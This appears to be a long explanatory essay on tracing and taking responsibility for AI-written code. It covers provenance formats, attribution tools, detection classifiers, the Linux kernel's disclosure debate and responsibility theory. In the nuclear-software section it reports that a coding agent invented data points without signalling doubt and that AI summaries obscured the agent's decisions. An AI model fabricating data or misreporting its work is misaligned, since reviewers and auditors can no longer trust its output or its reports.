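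They also applied the methods of five published studies to their own data, and each time, changing one choice changed the result. For Xia and Miller's finding about corrections, that choice was how to identify bug-fix commits. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgment, while AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched those that one of them had assigned by hand to 100 commits. The higher rate of corrections is therefore plausible, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found something similar with a different method, but it is less certain than either paper suggests.

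Studies of who maintains AI-written code conflict less than they seem to. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that people made 83% of the later commits to files that AI had created. That figure covers every kind of change, including new features, whereas the 69.6% share for agents covers only fixes in the first month. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the changes to AI-written code by every measure they used.

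### Code older than a year

None of these studies follows AI-written code for long by the standards of business software. Kraishan stopped after 90 days, and Xia and Miller stopped after 13 months. The oldest issues Liu and colleagues tracked were at most a little over two years old. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the long-term effects on maintenance as insufficiently understood.

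Stronger models have also replaced the ones that wrote the code in AIDev, and a current agent can run static analysis and fix the warnings before it commits. Undefined variables and careless error handling should therefore become rarer. But better agents won't necessarily prevent faults like the one in the refund module.

That module would do well on nearly every measure in this research. If nobody changed it before the auditor's question in 2036, it would have no bug fixes or reverts and would count as exceptionally durable code.

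## Records of which model wrote which line

Customers may never notice the refund module's missing euro, so the auditor in 2036 will depend on what people saved in 2026. Several tools now attach provenance records to code as agents write it. Some records are a single line naming an AI tool, while others contain the entire conversation, so an auditor could learn very different things from them.

### From a credit line to the whole session

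The simplest provenance record is a line at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which Claude Code adds by default. The Linux kernel project uses its own tag, "Assisted-by". The line is part of the commit, so it should last as long as the repository. The auditor would learn from it that Claude helped with the refund module, but not which lines Claude wrote, and possibly not which version wrote them.

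Line-by-line attribution is more precise. If the agent wrote the date calculation and the developer added the rounding in the same commit, a line-level record would show that the calculation came from, say, Claude Opus 4.5 and the rounding from a person. The insurer could also search these records by model, so if it learned in 2028 that this model often miscounted days, it could find and check every other line the model had written. But the auditor still couldn't learn from these records why the module pays €264.

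A stored prompt may contain the reason for a line of code, if the developer told the agent how to treat the cancellation day. A record of the whole session also includes the agent's steps, so it might show that the agent copied its day count from the routine for monthly contracts, or that it asked about the cancellation day and got no answer. It won't include anything the developer and the legal department agreed by phone.

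Signed build records trace software back to its source commit, not to the model that wrote each line. The software that issues customers' refunds is a package that a build service makes from the source file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines a record that links the package to its source. The record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the package, the commit it came from, and the service and settings that built it. SLSA's first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires that service to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds.

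With SLSA records and a log of which package ran when, the auditor could prove which version of the module was paying refunds on 11 April 2029, and so which customers it affected. The build record does not show who or what wrote the code.

### The fields of an Agent Trace record

A common format for line-by-line attribution would let one company's tools read another's records. In January 2026, the maker of the Cursor editor proposed one in *Agent Trace*, a draft (version 0.1.0) that defines what a record contains and leaves the software to others. The table follows the draft's example, in which an agent changed two files in one conversation.

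| Field | Value in the example | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 0.1.0 | Version of the format | Yes |
| id | 550e8400-… | Unique identifier of the record | Yes |
| timestamp | 23 January 2026, 14:30 UTC | When the tool made the record | Yes |
| vcs | git, a1b2c3… | Version control system and commit | No |
| tool | cursor, 2.4.0 | Program that made the record | No |
| path | src/utils/parser.ts | File the agent changed | Yes |
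| url | Link to conversation 12345 on Cursor's servers | Where to find the conversation | No |
| contributor type | ai | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | No |
| model_id | anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | Provider and exact model | No |
| ranges | Lines 42 to 67 | Lines that came from the conversation | Yes |
| content_hash | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | Short fingerprint of those lines | No |
| related | Link to a session | Other material, such as the prompt | No |
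| metadata | Confidence 0.95 | Anything else a tool's maker wants to add | No |

In the example's second file, GPT-4o wrote lines 10 to 25 in the same conversation, so the format can record several models working on one task. It can also label a line's contributor "human", but it has no field for a person's name. An auditor would have to look in Git to find out who wrote the line, and the format can't record who instructed the agent or reviewed its work.

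### Following one line back to its conversation

Suppose the day count is on line 18 of the refund file. The auditor runs Git's `blame` command, which shows the last commit to change each line, and gets the commit of 2 March 2026. The auditor then opens the Agent Trace record for that commit and file. Line numbers in the record refer to the file as it stood at that commit, so today's line 18 might be line 15 in the record. The range that includes line 15, say lines 10 to 25, is listed with the model's name and a link to the conversation.

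This lookup returns the wrong commit if somebody has since changed the line for an unrelated reason. If a developer ran a formatting program over the file in 2029, `blame` would return the 2029 commit, and the auditor would have to notice this and run `blame` again on the version before it. The fingerprint in the draft is meant for code that has moved, since a program can search for a block with the same fingerprint. But if the fingerprint covers the exact text of 16 lines, changing a single character in any of them changes the fingerprint.

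### What the draft leaves open

The draft's example of a minimal valid record contains only a version, an identifier, a time, the path `src/app.ts` and the information that an AI contributed lines 1 to 50. It doesn't name a model, a conversation or a commit. Without a commit, the line numbers can't be tied to a particular version of the file unless the storage system supplies the commit. The formal rules don't require the word "ai" either. An insurer could therefore comply fully with Agent Trace and give the auditor little more than a co-author line would.

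The draft also contains an error. Its rule for the version field accepts only two-part numbers, such as 1.0, but every complete example uses 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject them all. The mistake is easy to fix, but it suggests that nobody had checked the examples against the rules.

Linking to the conversation by web address keeps records small, but the link works only while its host keeps the conversation and gives the auditor access. If the insurer changes its coding tool in 2028 and closes its account, the records will remain but the links may no longer work. The format accepts any address, so the insurer could host the conversations itself if it keeps the same addresses working through ten years of changes to its systems.

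Cursor deliberately leaves storage to whoever implements the format. They may use files, a database or Git notes, which are short texts attached to a commit. The draft also leaves open what happens to records after a rebase. Rebasing moves commits onto a newer version of the program, and Git gives each moved commit a new identifier, so earlier records refer to commits that are no longer in the main history. Many teams also combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which has the same effect. Jujutsu, a newer version control system, avoids the problem by giving each change an identifier that stays the same after a rebase.

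### Git AI

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, carries line attributions over when commits are rebased. After each edit by a coding agent, it compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks any changes made between the agent's edits as human work. When the developer commits, it writes a Git note listing which session wrote which lines, along with the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the session. After a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order, matches their lines to the earlier attributions and writes new notes. Its tracking still has gaps, including for files renamed with `git mv`.

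The sessions are stored outside Git, on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or on the customer's server. Git AI also offers very large projects a separate server for the notes, so these may be outside the repository too. The auditor in 2036 might therefore need two or three data stores to have survived.

Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* bases its claim to accuracy on agents reporting their own lines and gives no measured error rate. Git AI is also no longer independent. OpenAI hired its founders in September 2026 to help show that Codex is worth its cost, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026). The tool also tracks agents from OpenAI's competitors, so its owner now has an interest in the comparisons people make with it. The notes are plain text in an open format, though, so the insurer could still read them without the company.

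### Tracybot

con/serve's *git ai* suggests using Git AI for attribution together with another tool that preserves the reasoning. Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, tried to do both in one tool, mainly to prevent intent debt. They object that a session can cover many unrelated tasks, so a link to it doesn't lead straight to the reason for a line. A link to a single prompt can be just as unhelpful if the prompt says "go ahead" and the plan came earlier.

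Tracybot groups the prompt that changed the code, the planning prompts before it, the agent's replies and the resulting changes into a "Tasklet". A developer can click a line in the editor to read its Tasklet and any earlier ones that changed the same line, so a later agent's edit would not hide the conversation from 2026. Developers can also export a Tasklet as a decision record that lists the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose. A person writes the record's section on reasons.

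Two of Tracybot's rules could fail on the refund module. With Claude Code and Codex, the tool treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning. If the developer had relayed the legal department's view seven prompts before asking for the code, the Tasklet could omit it. The other rule covers authorship after a person edits the agent's work. If the old and new versions of a changed block score above 0.75 on a measure of shared wording, Tracybot still attributes the lines to the agent. A developer who reformats twenty lines and adds `+ 1` to one of them could change every refund by a euro while the record still lists the AI as author.

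Tracybot's evaluation was small, and none of the participants used the tool. Five practitioners and two students discussed a demonstration of an early version. Later, 24 people, most with two years or less of professional experience, judged screenshots. Of these 24, 21 gave Tasklets at least four points out of six for showing the developer's intent clearly. In four of the five scenarios, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's choice of author. The researchers did not test whether the tool helped people understand old code.

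### TraceCoder

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) records test failures instead of conversations. Its agent writes a program, has a model create tests for it, and repairs the program when a test fails. A database stores each piece of the program separately. When a repair changes a piece, the database adds the failed test, the failure message, the round and the model's explanation. It also keeps the old version, so an auditor could rebuild the program as it stood after any round.

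The researchers tried this on 30 small Python tasks, such as converting Roman numerals. Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests. Of the 30 programs, 18 passed their first tests without repair, and 10 were still failing some test after the limit of six repair rounds. On average, 30% of a program's pieces had a recorded failure. That average may be too high, because seven of the 18 programs that needed no repair are also listed with failures for a quarter of their pieces. If those seven were counted as having no failures, the average would be about 24%. The database averaged 54 kilobytes per task, excluding one that grew to more than 5 megabytes.

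A link to a failed test is good evidence of why a line changed, because the software records the failure directly instead of relying on the model's later account. But the test itself may be wrong, and in several of the experiments the model that wrote the tests got the expected answer wrong. If the refund module had first paid €265 and a model-written test had expected €264, TraceCoder would have recorded why the agent changed the line, but the insurer's decision would still have rested on a model's guess. The system also records no reason for pieces of code that never failed a test, and the day count could easily have been one of those.

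### Session logs under a nuclear quality standard

Some software must already meet strict record-keeping rules. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) discusses TMAP8, an Idaho National Laboratory program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a US nuclear industry quality standard that requires each change to be traceable and verified by someone other than its author.

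The team had coding agents build two new validation cases, which compare the simulation with published experiments. Each change had to state how much AI was involved and link to a written description of the change's purpose and design. The developers added the agents' session logs to the pull requests. A person had to review everything, and AI review did not count. The team recommended recording which model version worked on each commit, but saw little value in archiving the models, since even the same version may not repeat its output.

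The agents made mistakes that a log alone would not reveal. In the first case, the published paper was ambiguous about a term describing how radiation damage in the material disappears, so the agent left it out. Human review and testing caught the error. In the second, the agent invented some of the data points it was supposed to read off a graph and expressed no doubt about them, so someone reading the log later would see no sign of a problem.

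The team wanted a readable version of the logs, but the AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". Bhave and colleagues propose instructing the agents to preserve important decisions, which should help when the agent recognises a decision as important. At the insurer, a summary might read "Implemented proportional refunds with tests" and leave out the cancellation day, which neither the agent nor the developer had thought of as a decision.

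In long sessions, the agents also overlooked written instructions. The team therefore recommends a small program that automatically copies the session log into every commit, rather than relying on the agent to do it.

Because raw logs quickly take up space, the paper suggests keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older ones. Simplifying the old logs is a bad idea for a system that runs for decades, because a ten-year-old log may be the only evidence left, while the developer can still explain last month's change. Ordinary file compression would save a good deal of space and still keep every word.

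### Records that are missing, altered or wrong

These tools can record only the code that passes through them. If the developer asks a chatbot in a web browser for the refund calculation and pastes in the answer, Git AI will mark it as human work. Tracybot doesn't look for such code either. Anyone can also delete a co-author line before committing.

Adding a Git note doesn't change the commit, which keeps the history clean but also lets somebody change the note later without the commit showing any sign of it. Git keeps a separate history of the notes, but an administrator can overwrite it. Notes are also easy to lose by accident, because an ordinary copy of a repository doesn't include them. If the insurer moves to a new hosting service in 2031, after it has stopped using the tool that synchronised the notes, they may stay on the old server.

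Cryptographic signatures are one way to guard against forgery. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, would add signed attribution lines to commit messages. The signature covers a fingerprint of all the files in the commit, so a forger couldn't attach it to different files. A rebase that changes the files would also invalidate the signature, so somebody would have to sign again. In 2036 the auditor would still need a reliable way to tell whose key made the signature.

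A developer can sign a false statement, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. A tool can also record the wrong model without anyone intending to deceive. When Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, a tool that copied the model name from its own settings would have credited the successor's code to Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Personal data and secrets in session logs

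Storing logs in the repository preserves them but also makes them hard to erase. Suppose the insurer's agent looked up real policies in March 2026 and the log contains a customer's bank details. EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data and often gives people the right to have it deleted. Each Git commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so to remove the details the insurer would have to rewrite that commit and all the later ones. Any provenance records that used the old identifiers would then no longer match commits in the rewritten history.

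Git AI scans sessions, removes sensitive content and saves them outside Git, so a company can delete one session without changing the code. Scanning works best on passwords, access keys and other content with a recognisable form, and less well on a customer's story in free text. Tracybot shares only snapshots of files that developers have committed, and Albu and colleagues list rules on access to stored conversations among the things still to add.

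Companies could avoid much of the problem by giving agents invented customer data. They could also store the full prompts and replies but only the names of the files the agent read, since the repository still has the files.

Developers have privacy interests too. Some participants in the Tracybot survey warned that companies could use the records to monitor staff. Developers who expect their boss to read every prompt may discuss doubtful points elsewhere, and the log would then lack exchanges that an auditor needs.

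### Detecting AI-written code afterwards

Without a record, the auditor could try to infer who or what wrote the code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reported an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying which of five known agents wrote a pull request. F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds, and 100% is perfect. But some agents name themselves in their pull requests, and an auditor is most likely to need detection where somebody has removed such signs.

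For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) deleted the co-author lines, links, templates and product names from the same 33,580 pull requests before training a classifier. The table shows how well the classifier recognised each agent from its descriptions and commit messages, compared with the score when those signs stayed in.

| Agent | F1 without self-identification | F1 with self-identification |
|---|---|---|
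| Codex | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Cursor | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Claude Code | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The agents that are easy to recognise have distinctive habits. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex wrote very little. Claude Code is the hardest to recognise, partly because the data contain only 458 of its pull requests. The classifier also distinguished AI pull requests from 6,618 human ones with an F1 of 0.89.

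Most of this would be no use to an auditor in 2036, because the classifier learned little from the code. On a more balanced sample, it scored 0.89 from the descriptions and commit messages together and 0.59 from the code alone. Pull request descriptions are stored on the hosting service, not in Git, so the insurer may have lost them. The classifier scored 0.77 from commit messages alone, but a developer may have written those. Agents' habits also change. When Ghaleb trained on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested on the rest, the score fell to 0.71 for Devin and 0.43 for Claude Code, even though all the pull requests came from a period of about seven months.

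When AI writes most of the code, even a good detector can be wrong about many of the changes it labels "human". Suppose agents wrote 900 of the insurer's 1,000 changes in 2026, and a detector correctly labels 89% of the AI changes and 89% of the human ones. It would label 99 AI changes and 89 human changes as "human", so more than half of those labels would be wrong.

Ghaleb also found that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests included a disclosure of help from an agent. Several of the studies comparing faults in AI-written and human-written code used the same collection, so the two kinds of code may differ more than those studies found. Git AI rejects detection on the grounds that agents should report their own lines as they write them. Detection is the only option for code already in service without such reports, and it can establish at most that an AI probably wrote the module.

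### Whether the EU AI Act requires a mark on code

Albu and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as one of the regulations that push companies towards crediting AI clearly. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. This duty is narrower than the citation suggests, and the list of content types doesn't mention source code.

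The Act's wording alone does not settle whether code counts as text. One could argue that it does, especially when the code comes from the same model that writes letters and essays. But the preamble justifies the duty to mark AI output by the dangers of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and deceiving consumers, and marking a billing routine would do little about those. The duty also applies only as far as it is technically feasible, and hidden statistical marks are harder to put into code than into prose because the rules of a programming language leave the model fewer words to choose from. Systems that assist with standard editing are exempt.

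The answer would not change much for the insurer, because the marking duty falls on the company that provides the AI system. Businesses that use such a system must disclose deepfakes and certain texts published to inform the public, and a private refund module is neither. The Act's logging rules cover high-risk AI systems in operation, not ordinary code that an AI system wrote, such as this module. Even if providers did have to mark code, an auditor who found the mark in 2036 would learn that a machine had written the day count, but not which model wrote it or what it was asked to do.

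## Who signs for a change: the Linux kernel's rule

A provenance record can identify the model that wrote a line of code, but a person still has to answer for it. Linux kernel developers have argued for more than a year about how to ensure that someone does. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Linux is the kernel in Android phones, most web servers and the machines of the large cloud companies. Its developers accept AI-written code only if a person signs for it.

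### What a signature certifies

Changes to the kernel end with a line such as "Signed-off-by: Christian Brauner (Amutable)" and an email address. The name in brackets is usually the developer's employer. By adding this line, a contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text the project introduced in 2004. A year earlier, the software company SCO had sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put code from the Unix operating system into Linux, and the kernel's developers wanted a record of how each piece of code had reached them.

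The signer certifies that they created at least part of the code and have the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence, that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it unchanged from someone who had made one of these certifications. The signer also accepts that the contribution and their name will stay on public record indefinitely.

The certificate doesn't cover the quality of the code. Someone who copied a fix from another open-source project without reading it could sign truthfully, as long as the licence allowed the copying. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* describes the certificate as a way to make a human accountable for every patch, the kernel developers' word for a proposed change. Many kernel developers treat it that way, but the duty to answer questions about a patch comes from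 the project's customs, not from the certificate's wording.

Contributors email patches to the maintainers in charge of particular parts of the kernel, and a maintainer who accepts a patch adds their own signature below the author's. The maintainer's signature mainly records the route the patch took. People who have examined the code and believe it is sound can add a separate "Reviewed-by" line, but they don't guarantee that the code will work.

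### The rule for AI-written patches

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about using an AI model to write a kernel patch, which surprised even the maintainer who had accepted it. Jonathan Corbet, who looks after the kernel's documentation and reports on the project for the news site LWN, describes the argument that followed in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025). Kees Cook thought a ban would be unenforceable. David Hildenbrand worried about contributors who couldn't explain their own patches and would pass his questions on to the AI.

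Steve Rostedt suggested a written rule that signing a patch also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. Al Viro thought every patch, whatever its origin, needs somebody who can "handle active questioning" about it. Levin argued that people, not AI, send patches, so the sender is responsible for the patch. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, wanted the rule to treat AI as "just another tool", according to Brown (2027) in *Zack's Kernel News*.

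Levin's December 2025 patch created the Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants*, which Torvalds merged on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log. Its central rule, unchanged since, is that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing rules, sign it, and take full responsibility for it.

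Later additions cover agents that look for bugs. The agent should try to reproduce a bug, then write and test a fix, but a person must send it. According to the document, an agent will generally write a better fix in the session where it found the bug, while its reasoning is still in context. An agent that repairs the same code years later won't have that advantage.

The duty to review goes beyond what the certificate requires, but a reviewer can still miss things, and the signature doesn't show how carefully they read. The certificate's licensing clauses also suit AI-written code poorly. A contributor whose agent wrote the whole patch may struggle to claim that they created part of it, and they can't list the earlier work the model learned from. When Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could check the copyright position, Levin replied that the submitter's signature was there for that purpose.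 Corbet pointed out that submitters are probably no better placed to judge it than maintainers.

### The dispute over the Assisted-by tag

A signature names the person who submitted a change but doesn't show whether an AI wrote it. In 2025 David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag for patches made with any code-generating tool. Levin preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" tag, which developers use to credit a human co-author. Hildenbrand thought a new tag such as "Assisted-by" would be more appropriate, and the project adopted "Assisted-by".

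Supporters of tags naming the tool wanted to trace code later. Cook had first opposed such tags but came to think they would help if someone needed to find every patch made with a particular tool. Rostedt hoped to spot patterns in the bugs each tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart thought tags would help with copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that information about tools mattered only during review, and that keeping it permanently was free advertising. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted the information in the cover letter, an introductory email that contributors send with a series of patches.

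The document's example of the tag shrank over the year. Coccinelle and sparse are programs that analyse code.

| Version of the document | Example of the tag |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, early 2026 | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` |
| September 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` |
| November 2026 | None |

The first version of the rule in the Linux kernel documentation required contributors to name the agent and the exact model. In a patch of 1 July called *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026), who maintains the kernel's file system code, proposed replacing both with "LLM". He objected that Git history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and couldn't see what the project would do with the details. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group ignored the rule.

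A day later Jeff Layton proposed doing that. He argued that contributors followed the rule unevenly, that it advertised proprietary companies, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. Pinchart (2026) quoted these reasons in a reply and said that a separate kernel document on generated content still asked contributors to disclose their tools.

Over the next few days the argument was mostly about review. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, did not care which model people named, but he wanted to know when they had used one so that he could review the patch accordingly. Vlastimil Babka had already objected, in the discussion of Brauner's patch, that nobody could enforce the rule because a contributor could always deny using AI. He argued that honest contributors would then face more suspicion than the others and would stop disclosing. Pinchart thought that hiding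 AI use also carried a risk, because maintainers who caught a contributor doing it would trust that person less and might reject their patches outright.

Other developers disagreed about what a tag should contain. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were secret. Another developer, replying to Layton's patch, asked how much AI help should count, from writing the whole patch to tracking down a bug that the developer then fixes by hand. Brauner quoted a list of suggested comments for the tag, ending with "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The last comment is a joke, but reviewers would most like to know when it is true, and the contributors it describes are the least likely to tell them.

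By 22 July Corbet had Brauner's shorter version ready but was nervous about applying it. He did not think it was his job to set policy and wanted to be sure of a consensus, so he asked the project's Technical Advisory Board, where the document had originated. He also noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags from patches before accepting them, which undermined the policy regardless of its wording. The replies were favourable, and by September the shorter version was in the kernel documentation.

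Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 30 leading developers agreed at a meeting in Prague on 8 October to drop the tag. About 10% of the changes prepared for Linux 7.3 by then had it (1,884 of 18,533). Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or abandon it. Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag might scare people away from AI tools, while Shuah Khan still found the tag useful.

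If AI had helped with half of the changes, the tag would have marked only about a fifth of those, and about 44% of the untagged changes would have had AI help. Anyone who used the tags to compare faults would have been comparing AI-written code with a nearly even mixture of AI-written and human-written code.

Levin sent a patch to remove the requirement the day after the meeting, and Kroah-Hartman now supported him, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers too, and insisted that what matters is whether developers understand what they submit. By early November the document no longer included the tag. Attendees still wanted contributors to explain how they had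 made a patch, but in the cover letter instead.

A cover letter is not part of the commit. The kernel's mailing lists have public archives, so a future investigator could probably find the letter. A company that copied the practice without keeping such an archive would lose the information.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that it will now be hard to tell whether serious defects came from AI-written code. That is a loss in principle, but a tag on a tenth of the changes couldn't have settled the question either. The post also argues that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where copyright covers only the human-written parts of a work. This probably goes too far, since human-written code keeps its copyright whether or not anyone labels the rest. In a dispute over a recent file, though, somebody might have to show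 which parts a person wrote.

The developers who wanted to drop the tag mostly asked whether it helped reviewers. The tag would have been more useful years later, for finding code from a faulty model, but that required the model's name, which was the first part to be dropped. Tools that record the model automatically avoid most of the compliance problem, but not the objection about advertising.

### Accountability as answering to a forum

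In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation and may face consequences from the forum's judgement. Publishing information is not enough for accountability unless somebody can question the person who published it.

Kernel review fits this account well. The submitter is the actor, and the maintainers on the public mailing list are the forum. The patch comes with a written explanation, anyone can question it, and maintainers can reject the patch. Pinchart's loss of trust is also a consequence, and a serious one for someone who wants to keep contributing. The signature identifies whom to question but can't ensure that the person has an answer. A submitter who pastes in the AI's replies, as Hildenbrand feared, is only pretending to give an account.

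Contributors become less accountable once their patch is in the kernel. A regular contributor still has a reputation to protect, but someone who sent one patch and never came back has little to lose by ignoring an email about it. Bovens would consider that person barely accountable.

The political theorist Mark Philp disagreed about the consequences. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), he argued that one person can be accountable to another who has no power to punish them, as long as the other can require an explanation. On that view, a volunteer could remain accountable for a patch even if nobody could punish them. On either view, a forum can judge only the account it receives. Maintainers may accept a fluent explanation that someone made up afterwards, and current AI models can write these very easily.

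### Nobody in control, or the wrong person blamed

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a normal machine fails, the fault lies with the maker who designed it badly or the operator who misused it. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

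Matthias's argument applies less well to coding agents than it first appears to. Nobody can predict exactly what an agent will write, but the code doesn't change after the commit, and a person can read and test it beforehand. The kernel's rule depends on the signer being able to do so. If agents produce far more code than the signer can read, the rule becomes a formality and much of Matthias's argument applies again.

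Daniel Tigard rejected the idea in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. A simpler objection is that someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable tool is responsible for taking that risk. This seems right for a kernel contributor, since nobody has to send a patch. But Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separated the difficulty of finding someone to blame from people's reduced ability to understand and explain what they do with AI. A signature may solve the first problem without solving the second.

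The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she used the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

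A developer who signs for AI-written code because all the tests passed may be in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, since tests show only what they check. Under the kernel's rule, the contributor takes full responsibility for code from a model whose maker signs nothing. Unlike the operators, though, kernel contributors can choose their tools, take as long as they like over a patch, and decline to submit it. A developer whose employer demands AI use and fast delivery has less of this freedom than a volunteer, so a signature that is fair to ask of a volunteer can be unfair to ask of that developer.

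Elish's concept has weaknesses. Calling someone a crumple zone assumes that they had little control, but she does not say how little is enough. A careless signer could use the label as an excuse. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

### When the signer cannot answer

A person can truthfully sign a change they don't understand, because the certificate covers only the right to submit it. The signature still records the licensing and who decided to send the patch, but it is very weak evidence that anyone can explain the code. Review reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the experiment with planted errors, participants who were looking for errors in code they had produced with an AI still missed a fifth of them.

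AI reviewers may catch some of what the signer missed. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers run several leading models on each patch and compare the results to filter out problems the models invented. This should reduce the number of faults, but it doesn't add another person who understands the patch, and a signer who trusts the models may read it less carefully.

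If the signer has left, kernel developers normally turn to the current maintainers instead of tracking the signer down. The project lists the maintainers of each part of the kernel, and a script finds the right ones for any file. The duty to answer therefore falls mainly on the current maintainers. A maintainer who also signed the change may remember it, but that person can leave too.

A new maintainer can owe an explanation for a change without being to blame for the original decision. Whoever signed carelessly keeps the blame, and nobody inherits it when they die. The new maintainer is answerable only for what happens after they take over, including whether they investigate a fault once they know about it.

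Nobody has to become a maintainer, and the kernel's list labels parts without one "Orphan". AI-written code may also drive away the people who would otherwise take over. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that the reviewer left because of the number of poor AI-generated patches. When code has no maintainer and no company has taken it on, nobody has a duty to answer questions about it, and the organisations that run it have to deal with any problems themselves.

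The employer is a more durable candidate for accountability than the individual signer. Bovens distinguished individual accountability from corporate accountability, in which outsiders hold the organisation itself to account and need not work out who inside it did what. An employer's name next to a kernel signature doesn't make the employer accountable in this way, because the certificate is the contributor's own statement and the company may move its staff to other work at any time. By contrast, customers and regulators can question a company that runs its own software even after the signer has left. Whether the company must also pay for any harm is a matter of legal liability.

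An organisation can take over the duty to explain code far more easily than the knowledge needed to explain it. Before a signer leaves, the company could have the successor question them about the code and write down the answers. At the insurer, the developer's duty would pass to the company in 2028, ideally to a named owner of the refund system. Without that handover interview, the owner would have to answer the auditor in 2036 without knowing why the module pays €264.

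## Checking code when no author can be asked

When a company inherits a module without an explanation, anyone with access can still read the code, run its tests, compare it with another version or try to prove that it follows a rule. This way, they can establish what the code does, sometimes with near certainty, and most of these methods work as well in 2036 as in 2026. Deciding whether the code does the right thing requires a rule from outside the code.

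### Reading the code

Reading the code can also reveal cases that nobody tested. Suppose a customer buys the policy early and cancels on 22 December, ten days before cover starts. The line `(end_date - cancel_date).days` counts 374 days to the end of the following year, so unless another part of the module prevents it, the insurer refunds €374 on a policy that cost €365.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 of the 32 participants judged code by different standards when a label said that a language model had written it. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors but untidier code, while those who trusted it less looked for logical errors. Provenance labels may therefore affect what an auditor looks for. An auditor who believes that models get the logic right could see a credit line for Claude and skim the day count, which contained the €400,000 error.

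When the code's author is unavailable, an auditor loses only the chance to ask about a puzzling line. But a question the author would have answered in a sentence may take the auditor a week of searching the archives.

### What tests preserve

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Anyone who can still run the module in 2036 can run its tests too. If the test for 11 April passes, the module still refunds €264 for that date, but the result doesn't show what the module refunds for dates that no test covers.

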